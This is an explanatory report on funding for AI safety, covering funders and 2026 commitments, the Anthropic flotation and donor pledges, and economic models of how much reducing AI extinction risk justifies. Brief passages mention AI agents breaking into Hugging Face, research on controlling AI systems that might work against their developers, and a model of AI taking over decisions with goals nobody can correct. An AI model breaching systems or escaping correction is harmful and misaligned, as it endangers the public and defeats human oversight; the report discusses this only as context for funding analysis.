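# Spending very large sums and paying high salaries to reduce existential risk from AI

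## Who pays for AI safety, and why much larger sums are now in question

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy intended to prevent AI systems from causing very large harm, including human extinction. Its technical part, alignment research, is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer. Many donors to AI safety give because they believe advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

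These donors and the people they fund disagree about how much money can usefully be spent on the problem. Some want projects that spend $100 million a year or more, and salaries that match those of AI companies. Others think the field is short of talent, mentors and judgement rather than money, and that easy money attracts the wrong people. Except for a few months in 2022, the disagreement mattered little in practice because nobody was offering sums that large. In 2026, the rising value of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic gave one foundation and seven founders hundreds of billions of dollars on paper. The founders have promised to give most of theirs away.

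The marginal return on spending is what the next dollar achieves, as opposed to what the average dollar already spent has achieved. A laboratory's first million may pay for its best idea and its tenth million for its tenth-best. Absorptive capacity is how much money a field can take in within a given time before extra dollars achieve little. For example, if two mentors can each supervise five newcomers, a larger donation will not enable them to supervise fifty next spring. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which the number of willing researchers rises when pay rises by 1 per cent. If a 10 per cent rise in pay brings 20 per cent more researchers, the elasticity is two.

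A selection effect is a change in who applies or stays, caused by the pay or money on offer. An employer that doubles its salaries may attract a physicist with a mortgage, but also somebody who would work on anything for that salary. Crowding out is a fall in people's own motivation to do a task, caused by paying them for it. For example, a student who checks safety papers out of concern might lose interest once a small fee makes it feel like a badly paid job. Donors have little feedback to measure any of this. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the harms from AI may only appear in the future, which leaves funders with few ways of learning which strategies work.

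### What the money buys, and who supplies it

Grants to research nonprofits pay mainly for staff and the computing time their experiments need. Redwood Research, which studies how developers can keep control of AI systems that might work against them, received $36 million in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), published by the news site Semafor. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that several funders had together committed more than $30 million to it during 2025.

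Some grants are much smaller. Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, keeps a running digest of funders called the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The bulletin reports that BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, an average of about $7,000 each. BlueDot's larger awards, of up to $200,000, let people leave other careers to work full-time on AI safety or biosecurity. Some support comes as computing instead of cash. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI systems run on, promised computing, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

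Some of the money also goes to advocacy and policy. Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants restraints on AI such as certification of data centres, liability laws and off-switches. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, pays people who make online videos and other media about AI risk.

Philanthropists supply most of the money that reaches independent organisations. Their giving was small at first. According to Campos and Schiff, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, relied on a few private donors. Since then, the dominant funder has been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of its funds, so the field depends heavily on one couple's wealth and opinions. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter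 from the CEO* reports that the organisation more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, to over $200 million across all its causes, including global health and animal welfare.

AI companies pay for their own safety teams and contribute to joint funds, usually in modest amounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of a little over $10 million in 2023 and now appears to be winding it down. Governments run institutes that test AI systems and award grants. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has raised £27 million for its Alignment Project and picked its first 60 recipients, but part of that money comes from philanthropies and from companies such as Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In the United States, two federal agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offer university teams awards of about $1.5 million for a year's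 work on making AI systems interpretable, controllable and robust. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff, which he sees as a reason for philanthropy to pay experts until regulators are ready to hire them.

### Yearly spending and headcount

Manifund lists thirteen funders, with how much each gave in 2025 and how much it expects each to give in 2026. These amounts add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

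| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Its own statement of September 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | An estimate, from $130m of grants in preparation in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target in hiring materials since withdrawn |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | "Up to" that sum, for all its causes |
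| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | A job advertisement of August 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Recommendations of its main round |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m | Mixed, in part private communications |

The total for 2026 is approximate. It counts a little money twice, because some funders give to others that pass the money on. A larger problem is that Coefficient Giving counts commitments, which may cover several years. The latest grant to Redwood, for example, is more than $70 million over two years. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reported committing $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

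Outsiders can so far trace about half of that billion. In mid-October, Coefficient's public database listed about $287 million of grants for 2026. Manifund names three more grants that are missing from the database and total about $240 million, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution. The rest may well be real but unpublished. Even so, the $1.85 billion figure better reflects what philanthropists intend to commit in 2026 than what AI safety organisations will spend that year. It also excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams and most government funding.

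Spending on AI development is far larger. Anthropic had about $895.4 billion of commitments for computing and infrastructure when it went public in November 2026, of which roughly $70 billion was due within twelve months, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Total expected safety philanthropy for 2026 is less than 3 per cent of that $70 billion. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's safety researchers use some of the same computers and paying customers use much of the rest.

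The most detailed headcount dates from September 2025. Its compiler searched for organisations that work on AI safety, visited their websites and estimated the staff at each. The estimates add up to the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical work, at 68 active organisations, and about 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, at 45. The total of 1,100 compares with 400 in 2022. The number of technical staff had grown by about 21 per cent a year since 2010.

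Readers who knew some of the organisations found counts that were too low and too high. One at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put his centre's technical staff at about 18, where the list had 10, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. One at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work. The list also counts Apart Research twice. The definition matters more than these errors, because the list leaves out researchers at universities and companies who do safety work without the label. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, includes them and estimates "several thousand people", as quoted in *Safety Research & Resources*, a secondary compilation. The field is small by either count. Anthropic alone has 5,300 employees, according to an Associated Press report that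 KSL carried in November 2026.

### The "megaproject" and the collapse of FTX

The worry that there might be more money than good ways to spend it predates the present boom. In 2021 Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, called for new projects that could usefully spend $100 million a year. He was addressing effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good, and from which much of the money for AI safety has come. Many of the movement's projects were small research institutes that would never need such a budget. Nathan Young then asked on the movement's online forum which projects could grow to that size. Such projects became known as "megaprojects".

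The word "megaproject" caused confusion because in project management it means a project with a total cost of $1 billion or more, typically a dam, a railway or a large computer system. Research documents how often such projects fail or overrun their budgets, and one participant in the forum discussion cited that record as a warning. Others replied that research institutes and grant programmes are different from dams, and that $100 million is well below the $1 billion threshold.

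The second answer is weaker than it looks, because spending $100 million every year without end has a present value of $1.25 billion at a discount rate of 8 per cent ($100 million divided by 0.08). A better reply was that a project can reach this size gradually. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, grew to $100 million a year after smaller programmes had worked. A plan that needs the full sum on the first day, with little room to change course, carries far more of the risk that the literature describes. "Megaproject" here means a project that could usefully spend about $100 million a year, however it reaches that scale.

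For most of 2022 such budgets seemed within reach, largely because of the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. His exchange failed that November. Nonprofits that had relied on promised grants lost them, and some grants already made were clawed back, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The remaining funders did not quickly make up the difference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, before its jump to $64 million. The jump surprised the fund, which had expected its main 2026 round to distribute between $14 million and $28 million.

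### The money of 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by researchers who had left OpenAI because they doubted that it was developing AI safely. Its shares started trading on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, and it raised more than $107 billion including private placements, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares closed the first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*.

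All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Each held shares worth close to $20 billion at the offer price, or $140 billion in total, which makes the pledge worth $112 billion, the figure in the report that KSL carried. One day's trading raised it to about $131 billion. In February 2026, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion. The company's valuation roughly quadrupled between then and the flotation, but the pledge only tripled, because the later figures imply that the founders together own about 9 per cent of the company, while the earlier ones assumed nearly 13 per cent. If the share price fell, the value of the pledge would fall at the same rate.

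Besides the founders, Anthropic itself and its employees are two further sources of money. The company plans to dedicate 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, worth about $75 billion at the offer price if the percentage refers to the whole company. Employees can also donate shares, which the company matches with shares of its own. Mint cites one estimate that around 2,800 employees hold vested equity worth at least $1 million before tax.

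The largest single holding belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns 26 per cent of OpenAI. At OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $850 billion, the stake was worth about $220 billion. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", its term for protecting society against the risks of AI. It has set no deadline for spending the money and has granted far less so far. According to a report of 29 September 2026 cited by Manifund, the foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. By then, three people had been publicly named as working on AI resilience there. As of 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of the grants it was finalising in June.

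Before the flotation, Nan Ransohoff, who heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up these holdings in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026). She counted $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for gifts by its employees, with OpenAI valued at $850 billion and Anthropic at $900 billion. Spending a tenth of this $370 billion each year would come to $37 billion. For her upper figure, she doubled both valuations and raised the rate to 15 per cent, which gives $111 billion, and rounded this to $100 billion. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so the new money would add between 6 and 17 per cent. Both figures are for intended spending. Donors may not find enough that they want to fund, as she thinks that suitable organisations are scarce.

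### How far off the estimate could be

Berger discussed the essay in July 2026 with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University who has long criticised large-scale philanthropy, at an event recorded in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Berger thought the arithmetic was reasonable as an order of magnitude, and his own estimate of the assets was perhaps $400 billion. He objected to the precision because both inputs depend on the share prices of two volatile companies, and there is no earlier surge of giving on this scale to indicate how quickly the money would come. Technology shares did prove volatile in the weeks around the flotation. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index had lost more than 11 per cent since early October, and it fell another 2.3 per cent on the day Anthropic listed, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street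 Hype*.

Reich thought that the estimate might be wildly wrong in either direction. In earlier waves of new wealth, he said, even the rich gave away only about 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, despite public pledges. Applied to Ransohoff's $370 billion, that rate would produce $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year, about a tenth to a seventh of her lower figure. Much of the money could also sit for years in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but let them make the grants later. But a donor who expects AI to transform the world within ten years has a strong reason to spend before it does. Reich's low case has more historical support, though many of these donors profess the beliefs behind his high case. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) supports the low case. Its author remembers similar excitement over the Giving Pledge and the billions in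 donor-advised funds, and expects less from this wave than its enthusiasts do.

Only part of the new money is likely to go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation also funds work on diseases and civil society. Anthropic's founders have named no fixed share for safety, and other causes are seeking the money too. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) argues that work on poor countries could use $50 billion a year effectively, for instance on new vaccines. About half of the $2 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to give away in 2026 is for AI safety. Berger told the audience in July that the new donors would defer to organisations like his on well under 50 per cent of the money.

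The source of AI safety funding may affect who receives it. Donors whose wealth consists of Anthropic shares could hesitate to support groups that want to halt or slow the company's work. According to Transformer, it is reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute will receive little of these donors' money. Some funders guard against such conflicts of interest. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and Coefficient Giving by default donates any stake it acquires in an AI company to the Against Malaria Foundation.

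Nobody knows what fraction will reach AI safety, but even a small one could matter. A tenth of Ransohoff's lower figure would be $3.7 billion a year, twice what the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. A tenth of the giving implied by Reich's historical rate would be $370 million to $560 million. The lower end of that range is hardly more than Coefficient Giving committed in August alone.

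## Working out how much spending the risk would justify

The $1.85 billion that philanthropists expect to commit to AI safety in 2026 is a large sum for the field, but it equals only about 0.006 per cent of the roughly $31 trillion of goods and services that the United States produces each year (its GDP). Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford's business school, concluded in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that in most of the cases he examined, the risk justifies spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year (about $310 billion for the United States), even for people who care nothing about future generations.

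His calculation starts from willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to eliminate a risk. This differs from the marginal return on spending. A family might pay $5,000 to remove all danger of fire from its house, but it couldn't work out from that figure how much safer the next $100 of smoke alarms would make the house.

### The value of a life, and the comparison with Covid

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure is an average over many small risks. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they pay $10 million and can expect to save one life.

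Jones multiplies the $10 million by a 1 per cent risk of extinction, which gives $100,000 a person. American GDP per head is about $85,000, so people would give up more than a year's output to remove the risk. If the danger lies somewhere in the next twenty years, they can spread the payment over that time, at $5,000 a year. That is between 5 and 6 per cent of GDP per head, which Jones rounds to 5 per cent.

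Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the population. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues calculated that people should have been willing to give up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid Covid, at an assumed mortality of 0.44 per cent. The sacrifice implied by the value people place on life can therefore be seven times what they actually give up. Another weakness of the comparison is that the 0.3 per cent died despite the precautions, while the output was given up to prevent other deaths.

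Neither calculation includes how much the spending would reduce the risk. In his July 2025 slides, Jones says of the life-value calculation, "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?"

### Jones's model

To include effectiveness, Jones imagines a typical person with an income y, who divides it between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. At the end of a period of ten years, AI either kills everybody or does not. The person chooses x to make this expression as large as possible:

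u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

The first term, u(c), is the satisfaction from consuming c. δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the life that remains if nothing goes wrong, and β reduces that value by about 1 per cent for each year of waiting.

Everything then depends on how spending changes the risk. Jones assumes this function:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

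With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Money can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. In his main case, δ₀ is 1 per cent, and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent, and no amount of money could bring it below 0.5 per cent.

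The person should keep spending until a further dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as a further dollar of consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Jones rearranges this into a formula for s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and v is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. A life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of average American consumption. With η at 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent. Jones's July slides use an η of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 per cent, which also gives 1.8 per cent. Jones rightly puts question marks beside both inputs, since neither is based on a measurement of what safety spending does.

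The full model gives higher shares, because its risk function makes spending more effective than an η of 0.01 would.

| Case | Best share of GDP, each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case: 1% risk, ten years | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk, instead of 50% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
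| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Twenty years until the danger | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The last row adds a future population as large as the present one and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old today. This gives the future much less weight than counting the trillions of future people some philosophers consider, but it still nearly doubles the result.

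Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. When Jones included one future generation, the average rose to 18.4 per cent of GDP and the proportion of runs with a best level of zero fell to 15 per cent. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the 65 per cent figure is not the probability that the country ought to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP.

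The best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar is worth more as consumption. Jones's approximate test for this multiplies ξ by the number of years in the period and by the willingness to pay to eliminate the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below one, the best amount is zero. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It would fall to 0.6 if spending could remove only a fifth as much of the risk or worked a fifth as well, and to 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1 per cent. So in the model, the best amount is zero if the danger is remote, and also if the danger is real but spending does little to reduce it.

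### A problem with the units

Jones's main result is inconsistent with the willingness to pay on which it is based. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point. Someone who valued a life at $10 million would pay at most about $33,000 for that reduction.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 working paper. The paper measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, so it counts the cost once instead of in each of the ten years. If the cost is counted every year, the first dollar spent in the main case buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending is justified only once the initial risk passes about 2.4 per cent. A risk of 5 per cent would then justify about 8 per cent of GDP a year, and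 a risk of 10 per cent about 16 per cent.

Very large spending can still be justified after this correction, but under narrower conditions. Jones's most striking claim is that even a selfish person who puts the risk at only 1 per cent should want to spend heavily. With the cost counted in full, heavy spending makes sense for that person only if the risk is higher, the spending is more effective or they have some concern for future people. If one future generation is included, with the weight Jones gives it, the best share to spend at a 1 per cent risk rises to about 5 per cent of GDP. In the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) still claims that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified in most scenarios without counting future generations.

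### Growiec and Prettner's estimate

Two economists in Warsaw and Vienna reach even higher figures by a different route. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the probability of an AI catastrophe into four parts. p₁ is the chance that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work better than humans, and p₂ the chance that such AI then takes over the most important decisions. p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. p₄ is the chance that its goals fit at first but nobody can correct them when they later go wrong. The probability of catastrophe is:

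p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If every part is one half, the total is 19 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner first ask how much risk a planner acting for all of humanity would accept in exchange for faster growth. Suppose AI would raise growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year but might kill everyone when it took over. In their preferred case, the planner accepts the gamble only if the risk is below 0.28 per cent.

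That threshold depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. The model represents this with a parameter θ, set at 1.5. At θ = 1 the planner would accept a risk of about 45 per cent, and at θ = 2 only about 0.001 per cent. When θ is above 1, even unlimited wealth adds only a limited amount of satisfaction, so it cannot make up for a sizeable chance of death. Jones found the same pattern in a 2024 paper, except when AI also halved death rates by curing diseases. In that case even cautious people would accept a risk of about 25 per cent, because dying from AI is about as bad to them as dying from cancer. Slowing AI down to make it safer can therefore lead to deaths from diseases that AI would have cured, as well as costing money.

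Growiec and Prettner then calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to eliminate the risk. With θ = 1, which makes the planner fairly tolerant of risk, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of all consumption, every year for ever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety.

The figure of 87.5 per cent measures only willingness to pay. Growiec and Prettner get it by comparing a world with the risk to one without it, and their model doesn't include how spending would reduce the risk. Jones does include this, though his function is a guess. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion about underspending therefore also assumes that money can buy a good part of the safety they put a price on.

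They also claim that the planner would pay at least 10 per cent of consumption a year even if the risk were as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates, which is less than 0.01 per cent. But their calculation assumes that AI has already taken over, and their own version of LeCun's view gives that a 1 in 200 chance. The calculation therefore uses a risk of about 2 per cent, 200 times his estimate. At their preferred growth and discount rates, the payment is 25 per cent of consumption, but allowing for the small chance of a takeover would cut it to roughly 0.14 per cent.

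### Dividing a company's computing power

Safety research also needs computers, and the companies that own the most powerful ones want them for other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that devotes 50 per cent of its computing power to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to serving customers. With this split, the company would within 18 months build AI that outperforms the best human experts. A regulator wants more computing power for safety research and has to decide whether to take it from customers or from capability research.

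Taking computing from customers reduces their service immediately. Taking it from capability research delays better models, as well as the day when development ends and its computers become free for customers. The delay gives safety researchers more time, but the company also spends longer running dangerous models at each stage. Gan finds that the better choice depends on the share of computing customers would receive once development is over. If that share would be above 63.5 per cent, customers would lose a great deal from a delay, so it is better to take the computing from them. If it would be lower, capability research should give up computing too.

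These thresholds assume the 50 per cent research share. Gan cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research takes that much, a cut to it causes less delay, and capability research becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use every computer the cut frees.

In the main scenario, customers give up 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received over the 18 months, about two months' worth, mostly early on. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the scenario starts from a lower risk. Gan assumes that safety research produces knowledge which reduces all later danger, so these drops are not evidence that the research works. He describes the numbers as a conditional scenario built on judgements about risk. His model is more useful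 for comparing two ways of supplying the same research. It also concerns a choice open to companies and regulators but not to donors.

### Doubts about the probabilities and the life values

The risk estimates in these models vary enormously. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that found a median estimate of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Growiec and Prettner list published estimates from below 0.01 per cent to above 95 per cent, including 0.38 per cent from a group of forecasters with strong track records. They concede that there is no historical precedent or close analogy from which to derive a number.

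In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones replied that a 1 per cent risk is enough to justify economically large measures, so nobody has to believe in a 90 per cent risk to want action. This is a good reply to people who dismiss the problem because catastrophe is unlikely. It does not answer LeCun, because Jones's model gives zero spending at a risk of 0.01 per cent, with or without the correction for units. It also does not answer someone who accepts a 1 per cent risk but doubts that money would reduce it.

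The estimates also cover different periods. Jones needs an estimate of the risk over roughly the next decade, while many published figures run to 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from AI at about 10 per cent by the end of the century. Spread evenly, that is a little over 1 per cent a decade, which is too low to justify selfish spending in the corrected model. People who expect very powerful AI within ten years would reply that most of the danger falls in those years, so the disagreement about how much to spend is partly about when such AI will arrive.

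Multiplying the risk by the value of a life is also difficult to justify when the risk is large, because the $10 million figure describes how people trade small risks against small amounts of income. At a 10 per cent risk, the multiplication gives $1 million a person, which most people do not have. Jones's model handles this part of the problem, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. At a spending share of 15.8 per cent, a dollar of consumption is worth about 40 per cent more than it was before. He also tries a value of $5 million, for readers who think the usual estimates are too high.

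Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept more risk to their own lives than humanity should accept for itself, because families and societies carry on after one person dies but not after extinction. If so, standard life values are too low for valuing extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner also warn that their model uses θ to describe both how people spread consumption over their lives and how humanity would view a gamble on its own survival, and no evidence shows that one number fits both. Since some objections to the life values imply that they are too high and others that they are too low, the objections make Jones's figures less certain without showing that the true ones are smaller.

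### From what society would pay to what donors should give

Some readers have drawn conclusions about today's funding directly from Jones's result. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarised his paper on an online forum under the title *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, meaning more than a thousandfold (an "OOM", or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). A New York Times column, which DT Next ran in India as *Future-proofing*, compared Jones's 1 per cent of GDP with worldwide spending of a little over $100 million in 2024. Commitments have since grown so fast that the gap is now closer to 170-fold.

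A gap of that size shows how much people might be willing to pay for safety if they could buy it, but a donor deciding on the next grant also needs to know how much safety the grant would buy. At $10 million a life, and counting only the roughly 340 million people who live in the United States, a billion dollars is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by about three in ten million. A donor who puts the risk at 1 per cent would only have to believe that the billion reduces that risk by about one part in 34,000.

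The donor cannot use Jones's function to determine whether a billion dollars would clear that bar. In the main case, the first billion lowers the risk by about one in ten million, which is too little. With an initial risk of 5 per cent, it lowers the risk by five or six in ten million, which is enough. But both figures depend on the guess that a full year of American GDP, $31 trillion, would remove half of the removable risk, and that guess is not based on experience with budgets of a few billion. The first few billion could do far more than a proportional share, because they pay for the best people and ideas. They could also do nothing, or even do harm, if the research makes AI more powerful. In his July slides, Jones lists the evidence on how effective such spending is among his open questions. There is some evidence on what research money achieves in other fields, but his model does not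 use it.

Donors also cannot buy everything that society might buy for 1 per cent of GDP. The 4 per cent "spent" on Covid was mostly lost economic activity, and the nearest equivalent for AI would be slower development. A government could use up Jones's whole budget by delaying new models, without paying for one additional researcher. Jones mentions taxing GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, and making international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. Donors can pay people to design and promote such policies, but they cannot impose a tax or sign a treaty.

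There is still good reason to expect private spending to fall short. Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps going because the others will continue whatever it does. A company that slows down bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone. Safety would then receive too little money even if the right amount were far below 1 per cent of GDP, and donors could fill part of the gap. This supports spending more on safety than companies would on their own, but does not show how much more.

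Donors also have other uses for their money. An American regulator may approve any measure that saves a life for less than $10 million, but a donor who believes that a health charity can save a life for $5,000 should hold AI safety spending to a much higher standard. If that donor counts all 8 billion people alive today and no future people, a billion dollars has to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 40,000 to match the charity. That is about 85 times the reduction needed under Jones's life values.

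## Predicting whether more money yields more research

Jones had to guess how much each dollar spent would reduce the risk. Nobody has measured this for AI safety, but economists have studied how extra money affected research in other fields, mostly American medicine and engineering. Funders give more to the laboratories they expect to do well, so comparing rich laboratories with poor ones does not isolate the effect of money. The better studies use occasions when some researchers received money for a reason unrelated to the quality of their work, such as a narrow win in a grant competition or a good season for the university's football team.

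### How a larger budget can turn into higher pay

Suppose that AI safety organisations employ 100 researchers at $200,000 each, and that donors raise the budget by 50 per cent, from $20 million to $30 million. To find more staff, the organisations have to raise everybody's pay by 30 per cent, to $260,000. The new budget then covers about 115 researchers, so donors pay 50 per cent more for about 15 per cent more research. Of the extra $10 million, $6 million goes on raises for existing staff. Including those raises, each additional researcher costs $650,000.

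The supply elasticity determines this split. With an elasticity of e, each 1 per cent rise in pay adds roughly 1 + e per cent to total spending: 1 for the higher pay and e for the additional researchers. The fraction of budget growth that buys more work is therefore about e ÷ (1 + e). For a budget that rises by 50 per cent, the results are:

| Supply elasticity | Rise in pay | Rise in number of researchers |
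|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 14% |
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 14% | 31% |
| 5 | 7% | 40% |

The figures in the table are for a budget spent entirely on pay. If 30 per cent of the budget is spent on computing, and the price of computing stays the same, a 30 per cent pay rise increases total costs by only 21 per cent, and the larger budget buys 24 per cent more staff and computing.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared US federal research spending from 1968 to 1994 with household survey data on the wages of scientists and engineers. He expected extra spending to raise pay more than employment, because most research spending is salaries and it takes years to train an engineer. Wages did rise significantly with spending, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work depended on defence contracts.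 Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers had little to do with defence and saw no such gains, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). They are a useful comparison group because a general boom in engineering would have raised their pay too.

Goolsbee concluded that earlier estimates of what research policy achieves might be 30 to 50 per cent too high, because they counted higher wages as additional research. If so, between a quarter and a third of the apparent effect was higher pay. The Forbes ASAP column claims that most of the money went into salaries, which is more than Goolsbee's correction implies. His estimate is uncertain, because his 27 years of data include only a few large swings in defence spending, and other things changed at the same time. It also describes the short run, and higher pay may later persuade more students to become engineers.

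Later reviews seem to contradict him. *Public Funding and Corporate Innovation* (Beck, Junge and Kaiser, 2017) found no evidence that public subsidies displace companies' own research. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviewed about twenty years of studies and concluded that both grants and tax breaks lead companies to spend more of their own money. But if a company has to pay its engineers 10 per cent more, its research spending rises even if it does no more research, so studies that measure only spending cannot settle the disagreement.

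Wolff and Reinthaler (2008), in *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, separated the two by estimating how subsidies affected both research employment and research spending in a panel of rich countries. Subsidies led companies to employ more researchers. In the working-paper version, spending rose by roughly 20 to 30 per cent more than employment did, so a 10 per cent rise in employment came with a 12 or 13 per cent rise in spending. This loss is smaller than in the example above, and suggests that over several years most of the money pays for more work.

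For AI safety, the loss depends on whom an organisation is trying to hire. The supply of ordinary software engineers is very elastic, because the field is too small to affect their pay and an organisation that needs ten can hire them at the going rate. But experienced alignment researchers number in the hundreds, and nobody can train another in a few months. If several new donors bid for them at once, the result will be closer to the top row of the table.

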